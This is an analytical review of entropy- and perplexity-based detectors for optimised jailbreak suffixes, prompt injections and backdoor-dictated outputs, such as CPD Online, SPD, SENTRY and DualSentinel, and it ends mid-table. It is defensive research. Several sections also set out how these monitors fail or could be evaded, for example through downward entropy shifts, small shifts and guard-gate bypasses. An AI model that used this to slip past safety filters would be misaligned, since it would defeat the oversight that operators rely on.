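*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports results for a filter that scored only the retrieved email. The filter caught 75% of injections built by token search on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false positives, and 68% on Gemini 1.5 Pro with a false positive rate of 1%. Windows of 20 tokens, twice the length that Jain and colleagues used, worked best in that setting, catching 81% with no false positives and about 90% with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The harmless examples were all emails, and the Google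 team expected more false positives on text with code, web addresses or mathematics.

Planted documents can look more predictable than genuine ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested fluent documents written to degrade the answers of systems that look up information before replying. On one question-answering dataset, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 12.2, compared with 29.0 for the genuine ones. The AUROC was 0.548 on that dataset, barely better than guessing, and 0.760 on a second. On a third dataset, of financial questions, a filter for high perplexity missed every planted document, and flagging low perplexity instead would have penalised the most reliable genuine passages.

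## Does a sustained change in entropy along the prompt give an attack away?

Fluent attacks get past perplexity filters because no single stretch of them is unusual enough to flag. But if a 40-token suffix makes the text slightly less predictable at every token, the small differences add up. Change-point detection is the standard statistical problem of finding where a sequence's statistical properties change. Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied it to prompts in CPD Online, a detector they presented at ICML 2026.

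CPD Online compares the next-token entropy $H_t$ along the user's message with that of the system prompt, the fixed instructions an operator places before every message. Users' requests tend to stay close to the system prompt's level, but an optimised suffix often raises the entropy and keeps it high, even if the suffix reads well. This is possibly because high entropy gives an attacker more plausible tokens to choose from, so a search can optimise the text without making it unreadable.

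### From entropies to an alarm

The detector first measures what is normal for the deployment. It takes the entropy at each token of the system prompt, $H_i^{\mathrm{sys}}$, and computes the median and a robust measure of spread:

$$\hat\mu_0 = \mathrm{median}(H_i^{\mathrm{sys}}), \qquad \hat\sigma_0 = 1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}\,|H_i^{\mathrm{sys}} - \hat\mu_0|$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the spread match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Medians limit the influence of tokens with unusual entropy. If a five-token system prompt had entropies of 1.2, 1.46, 2.0, 2.54 and 9.0, the median would be 2.0 and the spread about 0.8. The mean would be 3.24 and the standard deviation about 3.3, so a baseline built from them would hide most later shifts.

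Each entropy in the user's message then becomes a deviation from the baseline, in units of the spread:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}$$

The detector adds these up with CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

$$W_t = \max\{0,\ W_{t-1} + Z_t - k\}, \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The detector subtracts the constant $k$, called the slack, from the sum at every token so that small fluctuations don't accumulate. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set $k$ to 0 in their main tests. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long stretch of predictable text can't leave a negative total that a later suffix would have to offset. The detector raises an alarm at the first token where $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. It estimates that the suffix starts at the token after the most recent one where the sum was zero.

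Here is an example with a baseline of 2.0, a spread of 0.8, no slack and a threshold of 5.

| Token | Entropy | Deviation | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 5.75 |

The alarm comes at token 7, and the estimated start is token 4. No single entropy value is more than two spreads above the baseline, so a filter that looked for one extreme value might not flag anything.

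The estimated start depends on when the sum last reset. If token 3 had an entropy of 2.0 instead of 1.2, the sum would stay at 0.5 instead of resetting. The alarm would come at token 6, with an estimated start of token 2. The estimate can also be late, because the first token of a suffix affects only the entropies after it.

Real thresholds are much higher than 5. Alshaalan and Rodrigues show a threshold of 43.9 for the chat model LLaMA-2-7B. If the sum starts at zero, a suffix that raises entropy by one spread would need 44 tokens to set off the alarm, and one that raises it by two spreads would need 22. In their plots, the sum rises abruptly after GCG suffixes and more gradually after fluent ones.

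### Results on prompts with matched perplexity

The benchmark has 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request followed by an optimised suffix. They come from five families:

- GCG (200 attacks)
- AutoDAN (200), the token-by-token version
- AutoDAN-HGA (200), which uses a genetic algorithm
- AdvPrompter (312), which trains a small model to write suffixes
- BEAST (100), which extends several candidate suffixes at once and keeps the best

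Half of the 1,012 harmless prompts come from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues sampled them so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST. They repeated this for six open models. For each model, they chose thresholds on four-fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating until each fifth had served as the test set.

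| Model | Global perplexity, AUROC | Best windowed perplexity, F1 / AUROC | CPD Online, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

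A detector that flags every prompt would get an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data (precision 0.5, recall 1), so these F1 scores are less impressive than they look. Global perplexity scored exactly 0.67 on all six models. CPD Online is clearly better than that, and on the two LLaMA models it also clearly beats windowed perplexity. On Vicuna-7B the two tie on F1, and on Vicuna-13B and Qwen2.5-7B the gap of about 0.03 is smaller than the standard deviation of CPD Online's score across test parts (0.11 and 0.08).

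Since the matching makes global perplexity fail by design, the benchmark doesn't show how the detectors would compare on a service's natural traffic.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues give false positive rates for a smaller, separate dataset of 724 attacks, scored with LLaMA-2-7B. When the harmless prompts and the attacks had matched perplexities, CPD Online caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts. A 15-token perplexity window caught 82% and flagged 37%. They then used harmless prompts with perplexities about three times as high as those of the fluent attacks. CPD Online still caught 84% of attacks, and its false positive rate fell to 18%. The windowed filter now reached its best F1 by flagging nearly every prompt, including 99% of the harmless ones.

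The main benchmark showed a milder version of the same trend. When the harmless prompts had three times the perplexity, CPD Online's average F1 over the six models rose from 0.814 to 0.822, while windowed perplexity's fell from 0.773 to 0.744. So entropy seems less likely than perplexity to flag complex or multilingual questions as attacks. However, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose new thresholds for each set of harmless prompts, so the test doesn't show what happens when a service's traffic changes but its threshold stays the same.

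A false positive rate of 18% is far too high for a filter that rejects prompts outright. If 4.2% of prompts were attacks, about five out of six flags from a detector with these rates would be false.

### Where the alarms fall

Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that 79.6% of CPD Online's triggers on LLaMA-2-7B fell inside the suffix, compared with 17–46% for windowed perplexity. No attack set off an alarm before its suffix, so the other 20.4% of triggers were all harmless prompts. The 79.6% is therefore the detector's precision, not a measure of how well it locates the suffix. Combined with the F1 of 0.82, it implies that CPD Online caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts.

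A better comparison counts only the attacks that each method flagged. CPD Online raised the alarm inside the suffix for all of them. Windowed perplexity did so for 76% with one-token windows, 63% with five-token windows and 31% with 20-token windows. Long windows do badly partly because a window can begin in the request and end in the suffix.

CPD Online's perfect score is partly due to the test prompts, in which the harmful request is typically one short sentence. With a threshold near 44, a 15-token request would need to average almost three spreads above the baseline to set off an early alarm. A page of ordinary text before the suffix would create many more chances for an early alarm.

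An alarm can also fall inside the suffix without accurately marking where the suffix begins, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't report how far off their estimates of the starting point were. That error would matter to an operator who wanted to cut out the suspicious text and answer the rest.

### Accumulation or entropy?

The results could come from the choice of signal, from the way CUSUM adds it up, or both. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B by applying two methods, CUSUM and taking the highest value at any single token, to both entropy and surprisal.

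| Method | Surprisal, F1 / AUROC | Entropy, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 / 0.918 | 0.818 / 0.878 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 / 0.783 | 0.699 / 0.706 |

Accumulation raised F1 by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy. Switching from surprisal to entropy lowered F1, with or without accumulation. The improvement over windowed perplexity therefore comes from accumulation, and the detector would have done better on this model by accumulating surprisal, which perplexity filters already use.

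One likely reason is that an attacker's tokens don't come from the model's distribution, so their surprisal can repeatedly exceed the entropy. Summing surprisals captures this excess, which a sum of entropies misses.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy, arguing that the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it but not for surprisal. This isn't entirely convincing, since the model also assigns a surprisal to every token of the system prompt. A stronger reason might be that fluent attacks already lower surprisal, but surprisal still performed better than entropy on this benchmark.

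The ablation compares CUSUM with single-token scores but not with a plain sum over the whole prompt, so it doesn't show how much the resets contribute.

### Slack and prompt length

A plain sum would tend to be larger for longer prompts, and CUSUM has a milder version of the same problem. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives a standard approximation for how long CUSUM runs on unchanged data before a false alarm. For independent, normally distributed values, the average number of observations is

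$$\mathrm{ARL}_0 \approx \frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

As the slack $k$ approaches zero, this tends to $b^2$. With a threshold of 43.9, that is about 2,000 tokens. But entropies at neighbouring tokens are not independent, and dependence can make false alarms much more frequent. In one of Bourazas's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring values cuts the average run before a false alarm from 200 observations to 38. A long, ordinary document could therefore set off the alarm.

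The usual remedy is positive slack, which pulls the sum back towards zero when nothing has changed. The best value is half the shift one wants to detect. By the same approximation, a slack of 0.5 would allow a threshold of about 5.8 with no more false alarms than before. The detector would flag a rise of one spread after about 12 tokens instead of 45.

This did not hold for real prompts. Raising the slack from 0 to 0.5 lowered CPD Online's F1 from 0.82 to 0.77 on LLaMA-2-7B and from 0.80 to 0.70 on Vicuna-13B, which is worse than windowed perplexity. Lowering the slack to −0.5 raised F1 on every model, with the largest gain on Vicuna-7B, from 0.77 to 0.85.

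Negative slack adds half a unit at every token, regardless of the text. A 100-token prompt exactly at the baseline would finish with a sum of 50, so the score partly measures prompt length. The improvement may have occurred because the attacks in the benchmark tended to be longer than the harmless prompts. It may also have occurred because ordinary user text has lower entropy than the system prompt on some models, in which case negative slack corrects a baseline that was too high.

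The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the harmless prompts on perplexity but not on length. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a similar case study, in which length, position or surface appearance could account for a prompt-injection detector's headline AUROC. Scoring the benchmark's prompts by length alone would show how serious the problem is.

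### Attacks the threshold was not tuned on

CPD Online needs no training, but it does need a threshold, and in the main tests Alshaalan and Rodrigues set it using data that included all five attack families. They also held out one family at a time, choosing the threshold on the remaining families and the harmless prompts, then testing on the family left out.

| Families in the experiment | CPD Online F1, slack 0 | CPD Online F1, slack −0.5 | Best windowed perplexity F1 |
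|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| The same plus BEAST | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| All five | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

At the standard slack of 0, the F1 advantage over windowed perplexity disappears. It returns at −0.5, but it is only 0.02 or 0.03, and the doubts about length at that setting still apply. The comparison slightly favours windowed perplexity because the table uses the best window for each model and held-out family.

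The drop in F1 from around 0.8 to around 0.5 is less serious than it looks, because each test has only 100 to 312 attacks alongside the harmless prompts. If all 1,012 harmless prompts are in each test, flagging everything would give an F1 of only 0.17 to 0.38. AUROC, which doesn't depend on that balance, stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 for CPD Online at slack −0.5 and was about the same for windowed perplexity. Both signals still rank unfamiliar attacks above most harmless prompts, but entropy isn't clearly better than perplexity.

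CPD Online also scored higher than SPD, a trained detector, in a small comparison. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes SPD, which classifies prompts from the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of its answer. On an earlier set of prompts for LLaMA-2-7B, CPD Online had an F1 of 0.82 and SPD 0.78. On attack data released with SPD, CPD Online had 0.98 and SPD 0.90. Alshaalan and Rodrigues present these figures only as supporting evidence, since neither set is their main benchmark.

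### A gate in front of a guard model

A detector with many false alarms can still save computation if an alarm only triggers a closer check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD Online as a gate for Meta's LLaMA Guard. The gate accepted prompts with a low score as harmless, and LLaMA Guard checked the rest. They used their larger stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. The harmless prompts again had deliberately high perplexity.

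| Setup | Precision | Recall | F1 | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | None |
| With CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| With windowed perplexity | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | None |
| With CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |
| With windowed perplexity | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |

The savings in the table are for the threshold that saved the most calls while matching the best F1 to two decimal places. At the threshold with the strictly highest F1, CPD Online saved 22.3% of calls to the first version and 16.7% to the second, which is why Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite a saving of 17–22% in their summary for general readers.

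For the first version of LLaMA Guard, the larger saving was 7,301 calls, or a little over an hour of processing time at 0.55 seconds each. Roughly 20 more attacks got through, while false alarms fell by about 45. F1 hardly changes because these effects offset each other, but an operator may consider a missed attack much worse than a false alarm.

A prompt is blocked only if both detectors flag it, so the gate can never catch an attack that the guard would have missed. Alshaalan and Rodrigues conclude that their method extends coverage to attacks aimed at both the protected model and the guard, but extending coverage this way would require blocking a prompt when either detector flags it. If CPD Online's false positive rate in this stream were the 18% measured on similar data, it alone could then block around 3,000 harmless prompts. LLaMA Guard 1 alone flagged fewer than 200 harmless prompts.

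The stream also contained only attacks with optimised suffixes, so the measured recall doesn't cover plainly worded harmful requests, for which this kind of gate is most risky. These requests have much the same entropy as harmless ones, so the gate would often let them skip the guard, even if the guard would have flagged them easily. The protected model might still refuse, but the operator would have lost a layer of defence against the simplest kind of misuse.

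### Shifts the detector can't see

CPD Online sums only upward deviations, so a suffix that made the model *more* certain of the next token would hold the sum near zero. In Bourazas's example of a one-sided CUSUM that raises a false alarm every 200 observations on average, a downward shift of a quarter of a standard deviation lengthens the average wait for an alarm to about 970 observations. A second sum for downward shifts would fix this, but both thresholds would have to rise to keep the false alarm rate the same. Direction may matter, since Nikolenko and colleagues found that entropy at intermediate layers trended downwards on harmful prompts for Llama and Qwen3 models but upwards for Gemma.

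An upward CUSUM can also raise an alarm when the values spread out but their average stays the same. In the same example, doubling the standard deviation cuts the average wait for an alarm from 200 observations to about 15. A harmless prompt could therefore set off the detector if its entropy varies widely, perhaps because it alternates between boilerplate and free text.

A sustained rise in uncertainty does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong. *TERM* accumulates changes in attention entropy while the model writes its answer, but notes that harmless answers can also produce sustained deviations. It therefore uses the running total to adjust how strongly it intervenes in the model's computation, not to label a prompt as harmful.

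The experiments cover only suffixes added to a user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave adversarial text at the start of a message, and instructions hidden in retrieved documents, to future work. *Beyond Pattern Matching* proposes running CUSUM on GPT-2's token-by-token perplexity to find where an injected instruction begins in a document, but its author has not implemented the idea. Documents are likely to be harder than short questions because headings, quotations and tables introduce many innocent changes. A method that worked could help with investigations as well as filtering. For example, *PromptLocate* (2025), which searches for the injected passage directly, describes tracing an instruction planted among product reviews to the reviewer who wrote it.

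An attack can also be spread over several messages. CUSUM can track harmfulness scores across a conversation instead of entropy across a prompt, but *Breaking the Assumptions* found that most of the successful jailbreaks lacked the upward drift in scores that CUSUM needs to detect them.

CPD Online needs token probabilities, which a closed service may withhold. Estimating the model's uncertainty from repeated samples might work instead, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues haven't tested this. The baseline comes from one system prompt on one model, so an operator who changes either has to calibrate the detector again.

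Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an attack designed to evade CPD Online. This makes the comparison with perplexity filters uneven, since it includes attacks built to defeat those filters, such as AutoDAN. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may look for suffixes that cause only small shifts in entropy, and they recommend using the detector as a first-stage signal alongside classifiers that take meaning into account.

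## Do entropy readings inside the model or in its output do better?

CPD Online measures entropy at the model's last layer while the model processes the prompt. Other detectors take readings from earlier layers or from the first tokens of the answer. Inner layers might carry information about a request that the final next-token prediction leaves out. Several of these detectors have very good reported scores, but their results conflict on whether an attack raises or lowers entropy.

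### Trends at inner layers

Nikolenko and colleagues applied the logit lens to three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B. They converted the hidden states at eight evenly spaced layers into next-token distributions, which gave eight entropy series per prompt. They then checked whether each series tended to rise or fall along the prompt.

Their main measure of trend is Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of positions:

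$$\tau = \frac{\text{rising pairs} - \text{falling pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For the entropies 3.0, 2.4, 2.6 and 1.9, one of the six pairs rises (2.4 to 2.6) and the other five fall, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. τ ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.

Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the entropies' ranks and their positions, which is −0.8 in this example. The main text defines monotonicity as the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down, the example scores 0.67, because two of its three steps fall.

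The tests paired two sets of harmless prompts (UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak) with three sets of harmful ones (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT). These are the average AUROCs over the six pairs, at a layer about 69% of the way through each model:

| Feature | Llama | Qwen3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
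| Spearman's ρ | 0.801 | 0.762 | 0.800 |

The prompt's average entropy was less consistent across models than τ. On UltraChat and AdvBench, it scored 0.669 for Llama, 0.889 for Qwen3 and 0.617 for Gemma, while τ stayed between 0.793 and 0.826. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the way entropy changes along a prompt is more informative than its level.

The logit lens gives only rough readings, as Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge, because the model never learned to make predictions from its intermediate layers. They may also have misapplied it. *TriLens* (2026), which uses the same kind of reading to detect hallucinations, describes the standard method as passing the hidden state through the model's final normalisation layer before scoring tokens, but their formula leaves this step out. Without it, doubling the size of a hidden state doubles every token's score and makes the distribution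 more peaked, so entropy would partly reflect the state's size rather than what it predicts.

### A ranking that reverses

Nikolenko and colleagues also tried a third set of harmless prompts, from JailbreakBench, that resemble harmful requests in topic and phrasing. With these prompts as the harmless set, average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen3 and 0.436 for Gemma.

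An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing. At 0.348, the detector rates a random harmless prompt as more suspicious than a random harmful one about 65% of the time. The lowest AUROC was 0.090, for StrongREJECT on Llama. Reversing the detector's direction would raise that to 0.910 but lower the 0.941 on the original sets to 0.059.

The paper attributes the result to overlap between the two classes and treats it as a diagnostic, not a failure. But overlap alone can't explain an AUROC of 0.090. If the harmless prompts looked like the harmful ones, AUROC would be close to 0.5. A value this far below 0.5 means the harmless prompts generally score higher on the feature than the harmful ones.

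Some of the labels are also debatable. One "harmless" prompt asks for an email that gets a user to give their login credentials. But a few doubtful labels wouldn't produce a reversal this large either.

### Harm or length?

The study's "jailbreak" class consists of datasets of harmful requests, most of which contain no jailbreak technique. Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check whether any prompt obtained a harmful answer. The Llama and Gemma checkpoints were also base models, which haven't had the training that teaches a chat model to refuse. So the experiment shows that some datasets of harmful requests differ from some datasets of harmless ones, and the difference could be in length or wording. Nikolenko and colleagues leave baselines for both to future work.

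One reason to suspect length is that the appendix defines monotonicity differently from the main text, as upward change relative to total change. The one monotonicity score printed for an individual prompt, 0.297, seems to fit only this second definition. The prompt has 11 words, and its τ and ρ match a series of 11 entropies. Such a series has ten steps, so a share of them would have to be a multiple of 0.1.

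Under the second definition, let $R$ be the sum of all rises in a series and $F$ the sum of all falls. The overall drop from the first entropy to the last is $F - R$, so the downward share is

$$\frac{F}{R+F} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H_{\text{first}} - H_{\text{last}}}{2(R+F)}$$

The overall drop can't exceed the maximum entropy, but $R+F$ grows with almost every token, so the downward share moves towards 0.5 as prompts get longer. For example, if entropy drops by 3 bits overall and changes by an average of 1 bit per step, the downward share is 0.65 for a prompt with 10 steps and 0.51 for one with 200.

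A drop of this kind is common in ordinary text, since a model has little context at the first word. If the harmful requests were mostly shorter than the UltraChat and WildJailbreak prompts, monotonicity could separate the two groups without detecting harm. It would also make short harmless prompts look suspicious. The four JailbreakBench examples in the appendix are single sentences of 8 to 11 words, with τ values between −0.64 and −0.69.

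The scores at the earliest layers support the same conclusion. At layer 0, the model has combined the tokens only a little, if at all, so a reading there mostly reflects which tokens the prompt contains and how many.

| Feature and layer | Llama | Qwen3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, about 69% depth | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Monotonicity, layer 0 | 0.577 | 0.750 | 0.545 |
| Monotonicity, next layer tested (3 to 5) | 0.931 | 0.707 | 0.590 |
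| Highest entropy in the prompt, layer 0 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.742 |
| Average entropy, last layer tested | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |

On Llama, the highest entropy at layer 0 separates the datasets almost as well as the headline feature. A longer prompt has more chances to contain a high value, so the highest entropy might be another measure of length. Monotonicity is weak at layer 0, so it does depend on some processing by the model. But on Llama it already reaches 0.931 by layer 4 of 32, which is early for a signal that supposedly comes from the middle of the network.

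The last row weakens the case for reading entropy at inner layers. On Llama and Qwen3, the plain average of entropy at the last layer comes within 0.03 of the best trend feature at 69% depth, and an operator could compute that average without the logit lens.

These appendix figures are probably inflated, because each score seems to use whichever direction worked better. None is below 0.5, and some are higher than the corresponding figures in the main results (0.750 against 0.690 for monotonicity at layer 0 of Qwen3). Even so, these datasets are easy to tell apart in several ways, and a test with prompts matched for length would be much more convincing.

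### The first token of the answer

A chat model usually has one or two likely ways to begin its answer to an ordinary question. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* compared 1,000 harmless prompts with attacks and found that attacks tend to spread the probability over more openings, which raises the entropy of the first token.

Its detector, SPD, uses a classifier trained on known attacks and harmless prompts instead of a threshold on that entropy. The classifier's inputs are the surprisals of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the answer. All the attacks in the tests had succeeded against the model.

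| | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG caught | 99.75% | 99% |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) caught | 100% | 95.75% |
| PAIR caught | Not tested | 79% |
| Persuasive prompts caught | Not tested | 84% |
| False positives, general instructions | 0.25% | 12.5% |
| False positives, factual questions | 0% | 11.65% |

Perplexity filtering caught none of the AutoDAN attacks on either model. SPD also worked, though less well, on closed models that reveal only the five most likely tokens. It caught 85% of attacks on GPT-4 with 9.5% false positives, but the test included only 40 attacks.

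SPD did much worse on kinds of prompts missing from its training data. On Vicuna, a version trained only on GCG caught 98% of GCG attacks, and one trained only on AutoDAN caught 98.5% of AutoDAN attacks, but neither caught any attacks of the other kind. So each attack changes the start of the answer in a way that a classifier can learn, but the changes are apparently different.

SPD also wrongly flagged unfamiliar harmless prompts. It flagged 67.6% of coding prompts on Vicuna, compared with 0.2% on Llama 2. Adding 200 coding examples to the training data cut the rate on Vicuna to 8.6%.

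*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* flags a prompt if the model has low confidence in the first token of its response. It makes two adjustments to widen the difference in confidence between attacks and harmless prompts.

One adjustment divides the token scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. This can change which of two prompts gives the model higher confidence. In the paper's example, a vocabulary of three tokens gets scores of 10, 9 and 1 for one prompt and 10, 8 and 8 for another. The top token has a probability of 0.73 for the first prompt and 0.79 for the second. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. The other adjustment puts a short instruction before the prompt, such as a reminder that the model is a good assistant. This tends to raise confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks.

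The paper presents low confidence as the general mark of a jailbreak, but its results include clear exceptions. These are AUROCs for two attacks, with and without the added instruction:

| Attack | Model | Temperature only | Temperature and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 7B | 0.887 | 0.958 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna 7B | 0.171 | 0.796 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna 13B | 0.047 | 0.937 |
| Enciphered requests | Llama 2 7B | 0.964 | 0.990 |
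| Enciphered requests | Vicuna 13B | 0.303 | 0.888 |

An AUROC of 0.047 means that Vicuna 13B was more confident after the attack in about 95% of comparisons. Confidence separated the two classes very well, but in the wrong direction for the detector. The instruction accounted for most of the improvement. On Vicuna 7B, it raised AUROC from 0.162 to 0.786 by itself, while temperature alone raised it only to 0.171.

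Perplexity's ranking reversed even more completely on the enciphered requests, with an AUROC of 0.007 on Llama 2 7B. Their fixed format made them more predictable than the harmless prompts.

### Ten tokens of output

A single token is a small sample of an answer. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) proposes SENTRY, a detector that lets the model generate ten tokens and gives more weight to the ones that matter most for the meaning.

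To find a token's weight, SENTRY removes it from its sentence and measures how much the sentence's meaning changes, using vectors that represent the meanings of words. It then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. The score is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big[-\log p(y_i \mid \text{prompt}, y_{<i})\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose three tokens have surprisals of 0.1, 2.0 and 0.3 and weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The score is 1.45, compared with a plain average of 0.8.

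This score is a weighted surprisal, although the paper calls it an entropy. The model always picks its most likely token in these tests, so the score measures confidence and is closely related to the first-token signal above.

The main test used 50 harmless prompts written by a language model, 50 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, and the same 50 requests wrapped in a jailbreak. The table gives the average of the middle half of each group's scores.

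| Model | Harmless | Plainly harmful | Jailbreak | Jailbreaks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

Jailbreaks stand out clearly on the first four models but not on Vicuna or Falcon3. The jailbreak never worked on Falcon3, so that result is weak evidence about successful attacks. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute the detection failure on Vicuna to the model's weak safety training.

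The separation is less impressive than it looks, because all 50 jailbreaks for a given model used the same wrapper around different requests. For the DeepSeek model, the lower and upper quartiles of the jailbreak scores were both 0.81, so at least half the scores were practically identical, most likely because the answers began with the same ten tokens. If so, SENTRY was scoring the model's standard response to one wrapper, and the 50 prompts provide little more evidence than a single prompt would.

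In most comparisons, SENTRY had a higher F1 than either Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B or an unweighted version of the same surprisals. On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY scored 0.84, Llama Guard 0.63 and the unweighted version 0.69. On Llama 2, SENTRY and the unweighted version both scored 0.84. On Vicuna, the weights lowered F1 from 0.67 to 0.45, and Llama Guard did best with 0.88. Llama Guard was at a disadvantage in these comparisons because it classifies text by its content and had only ten tokens of each answer.

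A larger test used 600 prompts based on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. The jailbreaks were made with the same wrappers as before. SENTRY's F1 for jailbreaks was 0.77 to 0.82 on the Llama and Mistral models, well above Llama Guard's, but 0.59 on Vicuna.

False alarms are the bigger problem. SENTRY's threshold is the upper quartile of the scores on harmless prompts, so by design it flags about a quarter of them. The rate could be higher in practice. For Llama 3 8B, 50 harmless prompts gave a threshold of 0.21. In another set of 2,000 prompts, those the model didn't refuse had a typical score of 0.24, with quartiles of 0.13 and 0.34, so that threshold would probably flag more than half of them. This comparison seems to show that 50 prompts are too few for calibration, though Rubenbauer and colleagues read it as evidence that 50 are enough.

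### Answers that are too certain

Some attacks dictate the model's exact words. An injected instruction might tell it to print a certain web address. A backdoor, which an attacker plants during training, makes the model produce a set response whenever a trigger phrase appears. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) looks for these attacks through unusually low entropy, the opposite of what SENTRY looks for.

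In ordinary answers, entropy fluctuates and falls close to zero only briefly. When the model is reproducing a dictated text, each token is nearly certain, so entropy stays close to zero for the whole passage. Pang and colleagues call this an "entropy lull". Their detector, DualSentinel, computes entropy from the 20 most likely tokens and looks for several steps in a row where entropy is steady and averages below 0.01. At that level, the top token has a probability of about 99.9%.

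Harmless answers can also contain lulls, for instance in well-known phrases or plain facts. So when DualSentinel finds one, it stops the answer and runs the prompt again with an added instruction to rephrase the request creatively. If the prompt is harmless, the model will usually follow the instruction and the lull disappears, but a dictated text tends to come out again. The detector reports an attack only if both runs contain a lull.

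The table compares it with ConfGuard, an earlier detector that looks for ten tokens in a row with probabilities above 99%. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and XSum, a set of news articles to summarise.

| Models and data | DualSentinel, caught / false positives | ConfGuard, caught / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 96.7% / 13.2% | 98.4% / 32.9% |
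| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 96.5% / 5.0% | 98.0% / 17.5% |
| Llama 2, XSum | 96.5% / 5.5% | 99.8% / 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5, XSum | 99.5% / 4.0% | 99.7% / 16.4% |

Pang and colleagues describe their false positive rate as near zero. It was 0% for GPT-4o on XSum, but the averages above are not near zero. In their ablation, the false positive rate was over 14% without the second check, and adding the check cut it by at least half. Only flagged prompts need a second run, so harmless prompts took only about 1% longer on average.

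DualSentinel also works when the dictated text is only a few words long. It caught 92% of such attacks on the Qwen2.5 models, while ConfGuard, which needs ten near-certain tokens, caught almost none.

The method covers only attacks with a fixed target text. A typical jailbreak asks for instructions or a story, which the model composes freely, so there is no reason to expect a lull in entropy. Many prompt injections don't dictate exact words either. The tests also didn't include assistants that mostly write code or fill in forms, whose normal output has long stretches of near-certain tokens. The second check might not clear such output, because a request to rephrase may leave the required format unchanged.

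### Which direction means "attack"?

Across these studies, an attack can push the reading either way:

| Reading | Models | What happens under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy along a harmful request, inner layers | Llama, Qwen3 | Trends down |
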